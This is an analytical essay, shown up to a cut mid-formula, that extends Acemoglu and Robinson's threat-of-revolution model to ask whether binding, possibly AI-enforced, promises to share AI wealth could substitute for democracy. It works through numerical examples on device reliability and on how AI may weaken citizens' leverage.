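# Binding Promises to Share AI Wealth as a Substitute for Democracy

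## Why would citizens doubt an elite's promise to share wealth?

In a binding promise to share wealth, people who hold power commit themselves to paying part of their future income to everyone else, on terms they cannot later undo at will. AI could concentrate income among a few owners, and those owners, or a government allied with them, might offer the public a share while keeping political decisions to themselves. Possible devices include contracts, profit-sharing pledges, public ownership stakes in AI companies and agreements enforced by AI systems. Whether any of them could replace democracy depends on why ruling groups that could have paid people off gave them the vote instead, which is an older question in political economy.

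Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the best-known formal answer in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argued that nineteenth-century elites extended voting rights to head off revolution, because nobody would have believed an elite that promised to redistribute wealth but kept its power. In this threat-of-revolution model, the elite makes concessions only because the citizens could otherwise overthrow it.

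Here, the elite is the small group that holds political power and most of the wealth, and the citizens are the majority without formal power. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) note that the elite need not be the rich. In South Africa it was the white population, and in Argentina it was at times the military. But wealth and power each help people gain the other, so the rich and the politically powerful tend to be the same people.

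The same chapter separates two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from formal rules, such as the right to vote or to hold office. De facto power is what a group can do by force or disruption, regardless of the rules. An elite that excludes the majority from voting has all the de jure power, yet the majority can sometimes strike, riot or occupy the capital. The argument depends on such moments being rare. They are rare because people have to organise despite the personal risk, and the army has to fail to stop them.

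### The game

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides for a course at MIT, gives a compact current version of the model. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the elite's share of total income |
| δ | the elite's share of the population (less than half, and less than θ) |
| μ | revolt cost: the share of the economy's output that a revolution would destroy for good |
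| β | discount factor: the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give next period's income relative to this period's |
| q | the chance, in any period, that the citizens can mount a real threat |
| τ | the tax rate |
| C(τ) | the cost of taxation, as a share of average income |

Play goes on over an endless series of periods, and each period follows the same order.

1. Everyone learns whether the citizens are able to revolt this time. With probability q they are, and a revolution would destroy a share μ of output. Otherwise it would destroy everything, so nobody would attempt one.
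2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it sets the tax rate τ.
3. The citizens decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds. The elite then gets nothing, and the citizens divide what remains among themselves in every later period.
4. If the elite has extended the vote and the citizens have not revolted, the majority sets the tax rate, now and from then on.

Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same lump sum back, so the tax moves income from rich to poor. It also wastes some income, and this waste, C(τ), grows faster and faster as the tax rate τ rises. Even the poorest citizen would therefore prefer a rate below 100%, while the elite would prefer a rate of zero.

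The original papers use the same letters for different things, which can confuse anyone comparing them. In the 2000 paper, μ is the share of capital that survives a revolution, so a high μ means that a revolution destroys little. In the slides, a high μ means that it destroys a lot. Acemoglu's other work also gives θ, δ and q different meanings.

If the elite never shares anything, citizens gain from a revolution only when the elite's share of output, θ, is greater than the share a revolution would destroy, μ. Citizens live on 1 − θ of output without a revolution and 1 − μ after one. Population and discounting don't affect the comparison, because the same people divide the income in both cases and both streams last forever. If the elite takes 60 percent of income and a revolution would destroy 40 percent, the citizens would move from 40 percent of the old output to 60 percent. If a revolution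 would destroy 70 percent, they would end up poorer than before, and the elite could ignore them.

### Why the promise fails

Suppose θ exceeds μ and the citizens are temporarily able to revolt. The elite could lose everything. It can raise the tax and give the citizens money today, but they will compare that money with what they could have permanently by seizing the economy. One period of transfers may well not be enough to prevent a revolt, so the elite will want to promise future transfers too.

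Citizens doubt the promise because of a commitment problem, which arises when the promiser will later have both the power and the motive to break a promise. By tomorrow the crowd will probably have gone home, and the elite will still set the tax, prefer a rate of zero, and be free to choose it. Citizens can foresee this, so in the model they count on transfers only in those future periods when they happen to be dangerous again.

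In the slides' model, if the elite pays only under threat, the transfers are worth a fraction 1 − β(1 − q) of what they would be worth if paid every period, where β is the discount factor and q is the chance of a threat in each future period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-in-ten chance of a threat, that fraction is about a seventh. As q falls toward zero, so does the value of all payments after today's.

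Revolution wastes a share μ of everything, so both sides could be better off with a promise that the citizens believed. The citizens revolt anyway because their strength is temporary and they must use it before it fades. Even an elite that sincerely meant to pay would face this problem unless it could prove that it would still intend to pay later.

Concern for its reputation could lead an elite to keep its promise, since citizens could threaten to revolt at the next opportunity if it ever stopped paying. Acemoglu analyzes this case and shows that the elite can then credibly promise some payments even in quiet times. But an elite that stops paying keeps its whole income until the next real threat, and when threats are rare, the prospect of a distant revolt does little to deter it. The payments it can credibly promise for quiet times may therefore fall well below the rate citizens would choose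 for themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson reached a similar conclusion in 2000. Reputation allows transfers to prevent revolution in more cases, but it doesn't eliminate this shortfall.

Extending the vote avoids this problem by changing who decides. Instead of promising to choose a tax it dislikes, the elite gives the choice to people who favor the tax. The citizens turn de facto power that will soon fade into de jure power that lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartists, the British working-class suffrage movement. In 1839 he called universal suffrage a "knife and fork question", a matter of a good coat, hat, roof and dinner for every working man. A frightened elite could have provided these things at once, but only the vote could secure them for later years.

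The basic model assumes that the elite cannot take back the vote. The 2006 chapter gives reasons why the vote might last: parties and trade unions grow up around elections and would fight to keep them, and an elected majority may gain some control over the army. The chapter also concedes that democracies do collapse. Acemoglu's slides describe a later model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which elites respond to democracy by spending more on lobbying, bribery or force, and under some conditions this entirely cancels the citizens' formal gain. The slides also summarise a 2013 study by Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors, in which democracies raised more tax but had little or no effect on inequality. Any substitute for democracy should therefore be compared with this imperfect commitment, not the perfect one in the basic model.

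Democracy costs the elite more than paying only under threat, because the citizens' preferred tax applies in every period. The elite therefore democratises only when cheaper transfers would not convince the citizens. The slides also add repression to the model. In that version, democracy emerges only if repression is costly enough, and greater inequality makes the elite more willing to repress because democracy would take more from it.

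### When the threat never goes away

Counterintuitively, a well-organised working class that constantly threatens revolution is less likely to win the vote than one that rarely does. When the threat recurs often (high q), citizens know the elite will have to pay again next year, so they can believe its promises without any change of institutions. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this as a reason why nineteenth-century Germany, with the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state under Bismarck while Britain and France extended the franchise.

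In the 2000 paper, a single threshold separated the cases where the elite offers transfers from those where it extends the vote, which proved too simple. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, and the 2026 slides include a middle range in which the elite extends the vote only with some probability and revolutions sometimes happen. The basic logic still holds that citizens doubt whether they will be strong later, and anything that settles this doubt makes the vote less necessary.

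As historical evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson point to the riots that preceded Britain's reform acts of 1832 and 1867, and to unrest in France, Germany and Sweden. One of their best-known pieces of evidence is a set of remarks from 1831 by the prime minister, Earl Grey, about reforming to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey and finds errors in how they present the evidence, so the quotation is weak support for their account.

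Imperial Russia offers a sharper test because peasant unrest varied by district before reforms created new bodies of local self-government. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) found that peasants received less representation where unrest had been more frequent. This supports the odd prediction just described, which many rival theories do not share. But redistribution in the following years did not follow the pattern that the commitment mechanism implies, which counts against the model's account of what representation is for.

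Other explanations for why elites widened the vote don't depend on a threat of revolution. Acemoglu's slides list work by Lizzeri and Persico, in which part of the elite wants a wider electorate because it reduces costly political favours, and by Galor and Moav, in which owners of capital gain from a better-educated workforce. Acemoglu concludes that some evidence fits the threat explanation but much remains to be done. If elites widened the vote for reasons of their own, a believable offer of money would have removed only one of the pressures that produced democracy.

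### Why a contract does not help

People who distrust each other routinely do business by signing contracts. An elite could presumably sign one with the citizens, promising them a fixed share of future income in return for peace.

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining is costless, people will agree on whatever deal produces the most, no matter who owned what at the start. The political Coase theorem optimistically extends this to government. It holds that society can be expected to settle on the most productive policies no matter who holds power, and that the winners can compensate the losers. On that view, whether citizens had the vote would hardly matter for efficiency.

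*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains that a contract binds its parties because an enforcer outside their control can compel them to keep it. For ordinary contracts, that enforcer is the state. When the group that controls the state is itself a party, "there is no outside agency with the coercive capacity to enforce such arrangements." A citizen who sued over a broken promise would have to rely on courts and police controlled by the elite that broke it.

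The paper illustrates this with a small model of a ruler and a population. Citizens can invest in market production, which the ruler can tax without limit, or retreat into a less productive activity that the ruler cannot tax. The ruler sets the tax after they invest. If a contract could hold the ruler to a fixed tax, citizens would keep everything they earned above it, investment would reach its most productive level, and the ruler would lose no political power. Without the contract, and if past behaviour does not affect future play, the ruler would take everything they produced in the market. Citizens foresee this and retreat, which leaves both sides poorer.

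Acemoglu treats the first case as a benchmark with little practical relevance because no such contract can exist. Proposals for AI enforcement assume that AI could make such a contract possible.

A ruler can't rely on the citizens' promises either. He might offer to step down in exchange for a pension, but once out of office he could not make them keep paying. No one can enforce this deal or one in which he keeps power and shares his wealth.

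Repeated dealing again partly helps, because a ruler who values future tax revenue may hold back from taking everything today. This works better when the ruler is patient and expects to stay in office, and when citizens have a reasonable chance of removing a ruler who cheats. It works worse when citizens have an attractive untaxed alternative, since the ruler then gains less from cooperation. High output also makes seizure more tempting, so in some cases the only sustainable bargain keeps investment below its most productive level to limit what the ruler could take.

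Citizens are least able to secure a share of income that does not depend on their cooperation. In every bargain in the model, the ruler keeps all revenue from natural resources, because the ruler could collect it whether or not anyone else cooperated. Acemoglu was not writing about AI there, but the same would apply to wealth that AI systems produced without the citizens' labour, since citizens could not protect their share by threatening to stop work.

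Some laboratory evidence supports the general claim. *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014) reports an experiment in which people reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit. This held even when only some players could commit, and even when committing meant giving up political power. That last condition is close to the historical case, though laboratory players risk far less than a ruling class does.

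A constitution can bind an elite only if others are strong enough to enforce it. Otherwise, its clauses are just more promises from the elite. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, says that constitutional limits, the separation of powers and above all pressure from civil society can hold powerful groups to their word. One example there is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, when the move to parliamentary rule gave credibility to the government's promise to repay its loans. The promise became believable because the Crown had lost power to Parliament.

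### What a substitute would have to do

A commitment device, such as the vote, is any arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or worse for the promiser than keeping it. To replace the vote in this bargain, another device would have to meet three requirements, each based on a specific way ordinary promises fail.

A promise to share wealth must still bind the elite after the threat from citizens has passed. Payments made under that threat don't show that the promise is binding, because the elite would make them anyway. Once the citizens have gone home, the elite controls the police, the courts and probably the device meant to enforce the promise. If the elite can switch off the arrangement at that point, it gives citizens no more assurance than an unenforced promise.

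Citizens must be able to see that a mechanism for sharing wealth binds the elite. In the model, they decide whether to revolt based on what they expect, so a perfectly reliable mechanism that they do not trust gives them as much reason to revolt as an empty promise. They also have to be convinced before they stand down, because afterwards they will have lost their leverage. The vote has an advantage here, since people can understand a ballot without technical help, even if they cannot be sure that the count is honest.

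A binding promise must also cope with events that nobody foresaw. The game has one tax, two levels of threat and no surprises, so a fixed schedule of payments would be enough. In reality, income changes form. Acemoglu describes elites that respond to new technology by taking over the new economic roles themselves or by adding surveillance and repression, and a promise about the old economy would cover neither response. A pledge of a tenth of company profits would not cover wealth that later shows up somewhere other than profits. Voters can respond to such a change when it comes, because the franchise gives them a say over future decisions as well as a claim to money. A device that delivers only the money would need some other way to decide what the promise means in circumstances its drafters never imagined, and whoever made that decision would hold much of the power that the elite had meant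 to keep.

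## What would a fully binding promise change in the bargain?

Suppose the elite could set a tax rate that nobody could later change and every citizen could verify. The threat-of-revolution model has no such perfect commitment device, but adding one takes only a small change. The modified model shows what each side would gain or lose if a binding promise replaced the vote. The result depends partly on how much the elite can already achieve with non-binding promises.

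### How far ordinary promises go

A tax at rate τ benefits the citizens as a group by an amount G, measured as a share of total income:

G(τ) = τ(θ − δ) − (1 − δ)C(τ)

Here τ(θ − δ) is the income that the tax moves from the elite to the citizens, and (1 − δ)C(τ) is the citizens' share of the waste. The citizens' preferred rate, τₚ, maximizes G.

Acemoglu's slides give two thresholds for the revolt cost μ. One applies when the elite pays only while the threat lasts. The most it can then offer is τₚ in every dangerous period and nothing in between. The citizens accept this if a revolution would destroy at least

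μ* = θ − [1 − β(1 − q)] G(τₚ)

The term in square brackets is the fraction derived earlier for payments made only under threat.

The other threshold, μ**, applies when fear of a later revolt also lets the elite credibly promise a tax in quiet periods, up to some rate τ′. The benefit of that tax lowers the threshold further:

μ** = μ* − β(1 − q) G(τ′)

If K(τ) = τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ) is what a tax costs the elite, τ′ is the rate at which the elite gains nothing by cheating and facing revolution at the next threat:

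K(τ′) = [βq / (1 − βq)] × [θ / (1 − β(1 − q)) − K(τₚ)]

As q approaches zero, so does the right-hand side, and τ′ with it.

In the appendix to their 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson assume a milder punishment for breaking a promise. An elite that cheats can still avoid revolution by extending the vote when the threat returns. It therefore loses less by cheating, so citizens can believe less of what it promises.

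### The lowest tax that keeps the peace

With a perfect device, the citizens can count on the same tax in every period, dangerous or quiet. They stay peaceful if their share of income with the tax, 1 − θ + G(τ), is at least the 1 − μ that a revolution would leave them, and the elite has no reason to offer more than that. The lowest permanent tax that prevents revolt therefore solves

τ(θ − δ) − (1 − δ)C(τ) = θ − μ

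This equation does not include the discount factor β or the chance of a threat q, because the elite now pays in every period.

The elite still needs a reason to adopt a device that makes its promises believable. In the model, it can tax itself at zero and wait while the citizens pose no threat, so it adopts the device only when they first become dangerous.

A constant tax rate is also the cheapest way for the elite to give citizens a given benefit. Waste rises faster than the tax rate, so an occasional high rate wastes more than a steady moderate one. Acemoglu notes that an elite relying on its reputation would also like to even out its taxes, but often cannot credibly promise to. Even with a fully binding promise, the elite could not pay most of the money early on, because citizens would have reason to revolt at a later opportunity once the payments had shrunk.

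Democracy can prevent any revolution that a binding promise can. Under democracy the citizens choose τₚ in every period, and no other permanent tax benefits them more. If that rate leaves them worse off than a revolution would, so will a lower rate set by contract. Both arrangements therefore prevent revolution only when μ is at least θ − G(τₚ).

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published study. The elite is a tenth of the population (δ = 0.1) and receives 55 percent of income (θ = 0.55). A revolution would destroy 45 percent of output (μ = 0.45), and the citizens have a 3 percent chance of being able to mount one in any period (q = 0.03). People value next period's income at nine-tenths of this period's (β = 0.9). The cost of taxation is C(τ) = τ²/2, so the citizens' preferred tax rate is 50 percent.

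If the elite pays only under threat, the citizens stay peaceful when a revolution would destroy at least 53.6 percent of output (μ* ≈ 0.536). If the elite also fears a later revolt, it will keep paying a tax of up to about 25 percent in quiet periods, and the threshold falls to 46.3 percent (μ** ≈ 0.463). Under the milder punishment in the 2000 paper, it will pay only about 10 percent in quiet periods, and the threshold is about 50 percent. A revolution here would destroy only 45 percent of output, so none of these promises would prevent it.

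Extending the vote would be enough, because it works whenever a revolution would destroy at least 43.75 percent. In the basic model, this elite would certainly extend it. The middle range, in which the elite extends the vote only with some probability, begins where a revolution would destroy about 51.5 percent.

With a perfect device, the equation becomes 0.45τ − 0.45τ² = 0.10, and the lowest rate that solves it is one-third. The table compares the outcomes, with incomes as multiples of mean income before tax.

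| Arrangement | Tax rate | Each citizen | Each elite member | Share of output wasted or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0% | 0.500 | 5.50 | 0% |
| Perfect device | 33.3% | 0.611 | 3.94 | 5.6% |
| Democracy | 50% | 0.625 | 3.125 | 12.5% |
| Revolution | none | 0.611 | 0 | 45% |

The no-transfers row shows what people would earn if nobody could revolt. If citizens can revolt, the elite must choose between a binding promise and democracy. It strongly prefers the promise, because each member keeps about a quarter more income than under democracy and the elite keeps political power.

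The citizens get peace and a permanent income 22 percent higher than they would have without transfers. This is slightly less than they would have voted themselves and exactly what a revolution would have given them, so the elite gets the whole benefit of avoiding the revolution.

The device has an economic advantage because the lower tax wastes 5.6 percent of total income instead of 12.5 percent. The elite captures all of that saving, plus a further 1.25 percent of total income that would have gone to the citizens under democracy.

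In this example, the citizens lose only about 2 percent of their income by giving up the vote. The gap is small because the cost of revolt is close to the lowest level at which the vote would work. If a revolution would destroy half of output, the binding promise would need a tax of only about 13 percent. Each citizen would then receive 0.556, or 11 percent less than under democracy. The payment depends on what the citizens could seize in a revolt, so it could fall considerably if AI makes revolt harder.

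An elite under threat would want a binding promise even where ordinary promises could keep the peace. If a revolution would destroy 54 percent of output, a tax of about 23 percent in dangerous periods would be enough to prevent it. With a binding promise, the elite could instead offer a permanent tax of just over 2 percent, which would satisfy the citizens equally well and waste far less.

### How bargaining changes the terms

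The elite does so well partly because it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The citizens can accept or revolt, but cannot ask for more. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, finds the same pattern in a related game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler makes all the offers, so he pays the opposition just enough to make it indifferent between peace and revolt. He keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

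If the citizens could make the take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, they would ask for a permanent tax of 50 percent. The elite would accept, since a revolution would leave it with nothing. Incomes and waste would be the same as under democracy. The tax in this example can therefore be anywhere between 33.3 and 50 percent, depending on bargaining power.

The Nash bargaining solution is an intermediate case. This standard rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If no deal means revolution, the rule gives a tax of about 48 percent, with each citizen receiving just under 0.625 and each elite member about 3.23. The citizens end up close to their best possible outcome because their gain over revolution is so small that a much lower tax would eliminate most of it, while the elite gains a great deal at any rate in the range.

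The citizens' position also depends on what happens during the talks. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts. Powell (1996) adds the option of forcing a settlement, to study how the balance of power affects the chance that one side will use it. Citizens bargaining with an elite could also force a settlement, but only for a while. If the elite could prolong the talks until the crowd went home, it would not need to offer anything. To get more than their revolt payoff, the citizens would have to make counteroffers quickly and stay mobilised until the device took effect.

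If the citizens could insist on the vote, the elite could not persuade them to give it up by offering this tax. Any permanent rate below 50 percent leaves the citizens worse off than democracy, and a rate of 50 percent saves the elite nothing. A deal that made both sides better off than democracy would need a different way to transfer income.

The model allows only a proportional tax and an equal payment to everyone. If the elite could instead hand over assets once without reducing output, it could give each citizen an income of 0.625, as under democracy, and each elite member would still have 4.375. Giving citizens slightly more would then leave both sides better off than under democracy. This is the most favourable case for replacing a vote with a stake in the economy, because real transfers of ownership would have costs of their own.

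### What else the result depends on

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write that they use Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". Some of what they leave out matters more to a substitute for democracy than it did to their account of the vote.

One simplification is that the citizens act as a single player. In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson justified this by assuming that rebels can deny a share of the gains to anyone who stayed home, so nobody benefits from letting others take the risk. They set aside the problem that people may stay home because they expect everyone else to. They also assumed that the government cannot pay different people different amounts. Without these assumptions, an elite could make binding promises only to the groups able to organise a revolt. The vote is harder to divide in this way because, in their model, extending it to some of the poor works as a commitment only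 if the poor become the majority of voters.

The elite must also know exactly how much the citizens will accept. In a similar game in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), the elite redistributes just enough that the citizens gain nothing by revolting, so revolts never happen. The paper proposes, as a next step, making the elite unsure how the citizens will behave, for instance how quickly they adapt to their circumstances. Some revolts would then occur.

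In the worked example, a small mistake about how much output a revolution would destroy could be enough to cause one. If the loss would be 44 percent instead of 45, the tax needed to prevent a revolution rises from 33.3 to 42.5 percent. An elite that had promised only a third would face a revolt, even if it added emergency payments. A cautious elite might therefore offer 42.5 percent from the start, which would give each citizen 0.622 and each elite member 3.49. Uncertainty can thus win the citizens better terms, at some risk of a revolution that neither side wants.

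Part of the device's advantage comes from treating the vote as all or nothing. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction that Acemoglu and Robinson issued, treats democratisation as a matter of degree. An elite that can concede a little power at a time can also keep the citizens' payoff close to what they would get from revolting. Suppose that in each period, after the citizens decide whether to revolt, a lottery gave them control of the tax eight times out of nine. Their expected payoff would be 0.611, as with the device, and each elite member's would be 3.39. That is better for the elite than full democracy, but worse than the 3.94 it gets from a steady tax.

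In Paine's game, sharing power can also raise the amount a ruler has to pay the opposition, because an opposition with cabinet posts or a place in the army is more likely to win a later revolt. Suppose that fighting would destroy 20 percent of output, and that the opposition would win 60 percent of the time now but 90 percent of the time after it gained a share of power. If the ruler shared power, he would have to give the opposition 0.72 of output, which is what it could then expect from fighting, and would keep only 0.28. He would expect 0.32 from fighting now, so he would fight. A binding payment that didn't strengthen the opposition would only have to match the 0.48 it expects from fighting now, which would leave the ruler 0.52. Such a payment could therefore prevent a war that power-sharing could not.

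But the opposition's new strength can also help it defend what it has won. Paine extends the model to rulers who sometimes get a chance to go back on the deal, and finds that under some conditions peace is possible only if the deal shifts power in a way that makes such chances rarer. A binding device that left the opposition weak would have to hold without the opposition's strength to protect it.

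The worked example also leaves out repression. In the version with repression, Acemoglu assumes that it always works and costs the elite a share of its income in each period when a threat arises. The device costs the elite 28 percent of its income in every period. Because threats are rare, repression would cost the equivalent of only 12.7 percent of income per period, even if it used up the elite's entire income whenever a threat arose. An elite that could rely on repression would therefore offer neither the device nor the vote. A cheaper concession makes repression less attractive, but the citizens still need the elite to be unable to repress them easily.

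Finally, everyone in the model cares only about income. But a successful revolution or the vote would also let the citizens govern themselves, and the device would not. If they valued self-government at more than about 1.4 percent of mean income per period, even a permanent tax of 50 percent could not make the device as attractive as revolution, but the vote would still be as attractive as revolution.

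## How reliable must the promise be once AI makes revolt harder?

A perfect device would let the elite in the worked example keep the peace with a permanent tax of one-third, but any real device could fail. A later government might repeal a law, a company might move its profits abroad, or the people in charge might find a way to switch off the system that enforces the deal.

The survival rate, s, is the probability that a device binding in one period still binds in the next. Suppose that once the device fails, transfers stop for good and the citizens never get another chance to revolt. This assumption is harsh, but it matches what many writers fear from advanced AI. The figures below extend the same illustrative example.

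### The survival-rate condition

When the citizens are able to revolt, they compare two gains over a life without transfers. A revolution would raise their income by θ − μ of the old output in every period, which is worth (θ − μ)/(1 − β) today. The device gives them G(τ) now. It gives them G(τ) again next period with probability s, in the period after that with probability s², and so on. After discounting, these payments add up to G(τ)/(1 − βs). The citizens therefore stay peaceful if

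G(τ)/(1 − βs) ≥ (θ − μ)/(1 − β)

where G(τ) is the citizens' benefit from the tax, as before.

A perfect device has s = 1, so the earlier condition applies. A device that can fail must deliver more while it lasts, to make up for the periods when it may be gone. It must deliver a benefit of θ − μ multiplied by 1 + β(1 − s)/(1 − β). With a discount factor of 0.9, each percentage point of failure risk raises the required benefit by 9 percent of θ − μ.

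The tax itself has to rise by more than 9 percent, because higher rates waste more. If the promise has a half-percent risk of failing each period, the required tax rises from 33 to 37 percent, and a 1 percent risk raises it to 41 percent. At a risk of about 1.4 percent, the required tax reaches 50 percent, the rate that benefits the citizens most, so no tax is enough if the risk is any higher.

This is a demanding standard. A device at the limit would last 72 periods on average and have an even chance of lasting 50. If a period is a year, the citizens would reject a promise that would probably still hold after many of them had died.

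The limit depends heavily on how patient citizens are. It falls to about 0.7 percent with a discount factor of 0.95 and to about 0.3 percent with 0.98, because patient citizens care more about distant periods, when the device may have failed. The assumption that citizens can never threaten revolt again after a failure matters less. If they had a 3 percent chance of regaining that threat in each period after a failure, and could then recover what a revolution was worth, the limit would rise only to about 1.8 percent.

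When the promise is signed, the elite bears the cost of unreliability, because it has to offer a higher tax to give the citizens the same expected value, and the higher tax wastes more. Removing a 1 percent risk would save the elite the equivalent of 2.2 percent of total income per period, so an elite under threat has good reason to build the device well. Afterwards, the elite has a reason to break the device, because doing so would save it the 19 percent of total income that the 41 percent tax costs it each period.

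### The vote can fail too

It would be unfair to compare a fallible device with a permanent vote, because the vote can also be lost. In a later version of the model in Acemoglu's slides, society switches back and forth between democracy and elite rule.

The same condition applies to the vote if s stands for the chance that the vote survives. Voters choose a tax of 50 percent, so the vote prevents revolt only if the risk of losing it is also below about 1.4 percent per period. An elite that pays as little as possible will give citizens exactly what a revolution is worth, however reliable its device, so citizens should prefer the vote to that offer as long as their risk of losing the vote is below 1.4 percent. If the risk were 3 percent, the vote would be worth 11 percent less than the gain from revolution and would not prevent a revolt, while a device with a 1 percent risk still could.

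The historical record favours the vote, at least in established democracies. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups. But this record comes from a time when governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, argues that a state which no longer depended on its citizens would have less to lose by rolling back their power.

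*The window for political revolution is closing soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this worry to both arrangements. It describes a society that has voted itself a basic income after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can. If democracy then failed, nobody could restore it by revolt, and the rulers would have no reason to keep paying the income.

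As AI makes revolt harder, a binding promise to share wealth becomes a better substitute for the vote only if its survival does not depend on citizens' power. A law guaranteeing everyone a share of AI profits would not meet this condition if the elite controlled the courts and police, because citizens' loss of leverage would endanger both the law and the vote.

### The falling price of peace

In the example so far, a revolution destroys 45 percent of output. AI could raise that share, for instance if production came to depend on data centres that fighting would wreck. The table shows how the deal changes as that share rises and everything else stays the same. Incomes are multiples of mean income before tax.

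| Revolt cost (μ) | Tax with a perfect device | Tax with a 1% failure risk | Highest failure risk a tax can offset | Each citizen's income with a perfect device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 33.3% | 41.2% | 1.4% | 0.611 |
| 47.5% | 21.1% | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.583 |
| 50% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 13.9% | 0.556 |
| 52.5% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 38.9% | 0.528 |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | any | 0.500 |

At a revolt cost of 55 percent, the elite does not have to offer anything, because a revolt would destroy as much as the elite now takes.

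In the model, the device can also be much less reliable as AI makes revolt harder. When a revolution would destroy half of output, a device with a life expectancy of about seven periods could prevent revolt, provided the tax was 50 percent while the device lasted. This is bad for citizens, who accept a less reliable promise because revolt has become a worse alternative. A device reliable enough to prevent revolt may still be far too unreliable to protect them over a lifetime.

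AI could also raise the elite's share of income, which would make revolt more attractive. If the share rose from 55 to 70 percent while the revolt cost rose to 55 percent, citizens would again have something to gain from revolution, and the required tax would return to one-third. The required tax falls to zero only if the revolt cost reaches the elite's share.

The elite's choice also depends on how much repression costs. If a revolution would destroy half of output, the elite would prefer a perfectly reliable promise to repression whenever repression used up more than 83 percent of its income in each dangerous period. If a revolution would destroy 52.5 percent of output, the threshold falls to 38 percent. Making revolt harder makes the promise more attractive relative to repression, unless AI also makes repression cheaper.

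### Would AI really weaken the citizens?

Many writers expect AI to make it easier for governments to use force. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments have always needed people to staff their police and armies, and that those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance could let a state break up unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. Hadshar adds that strikes and uprisings would be less effective if people had no valuable labour to withhold or force to exert.

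Owners of capital have always depended on other people's skills and labour. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

These arguments concern different parts of the model. Surveillance makes it harder for citizens to organise, which lowers the chance of a threat, q. Automated police and soldiers make repression cheaper. Neither necessarily changes the share of output that a revolution would destroy. Some dependence on people may also remain. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another LessWrong post, accepts the general argument but notes that autonomous forces would still need supply chains and maintenance.

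The doubters mostly argue that people will resist before the change is complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating citizens as onlookers. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised revolt, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–12. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay on the website of Peter Turchin, who studies political instability, identifies a surplus of young people with advanced degrees as the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. AI now threatens the jobs of people with such degrees.

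These arguments give good reasons to expect conflict but weaker ones to expect the citizens to win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking often did not last long and that current protests against AI are too small to stop its spread. In the model, angry professionals could make threats more frequent for a while without making a later revolt easier.

AI might also weaken the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe one path on which the state becomes despotic, with vast powers of surveillance, and another on which private groups with powerful AI undermine the government's ability to rule. The second path would not necessarily help citizens, since a private group strong enough to defy the state could also refuse to share its wealth. Hadshar lists several things that might keep power spread out, including strong competition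 between AI companies, limits on what AI can do, and a fear among would-be rulers that their own AI systems might turn on them.

### Who gains by waiting

If citizens' leverage is going to fall, they should want a binding deal as soon as possible. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, likewise argues that such taxes must pass before governments come to depend on AI revenue and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

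The elite has the opposite interest. In the example, each elite member has an income of 3.94 if the elite signs when the revolt cost is 45 percent, but would keep 5.50 if it could wait until the cost reached 55 percent. The elite cannot wait while the citizens are threatening to revolt, but threats are rare. Suppose that AI will make revolt pointless after ten more periods. With a 3 percent chance of a threat in each period, the elite has a 74 percent chance of reaching that point without having to offer anything.

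An elite that thought this way would want to prepare the device but not sign it. It could then offer the device instead of the vote if a threat appeared, and would otherwise never have to use it.

The prospect of AI also weakens the promises the elite can make when citizens threaten revolt. Ordinary promises, backed by the fear of later revolts, were enough to prevent one if a revolution would destroy at least 46.3 percent of output. If everyone believes the present threat is the last, the elite can credibly offer only one period of taxation, which prevents revolt only if a revolution would destroy at least 53.9 percent. Citizens who might once have accepted a promise would then have to insist on the vote or a binding device, or revolt while they still could.

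They might not have long to negotiate. *Crisis without Collapse* models revolt as a response to a sudden drop in living standards. People gradually get used to being poorer and become less willing to risk what they have left, so the opportunity closes even if nothing improves. The length of the opportunity depends on how quickly people adapt and how large the shock was:

length ≈ (1/γ) ln(Δ/ε)

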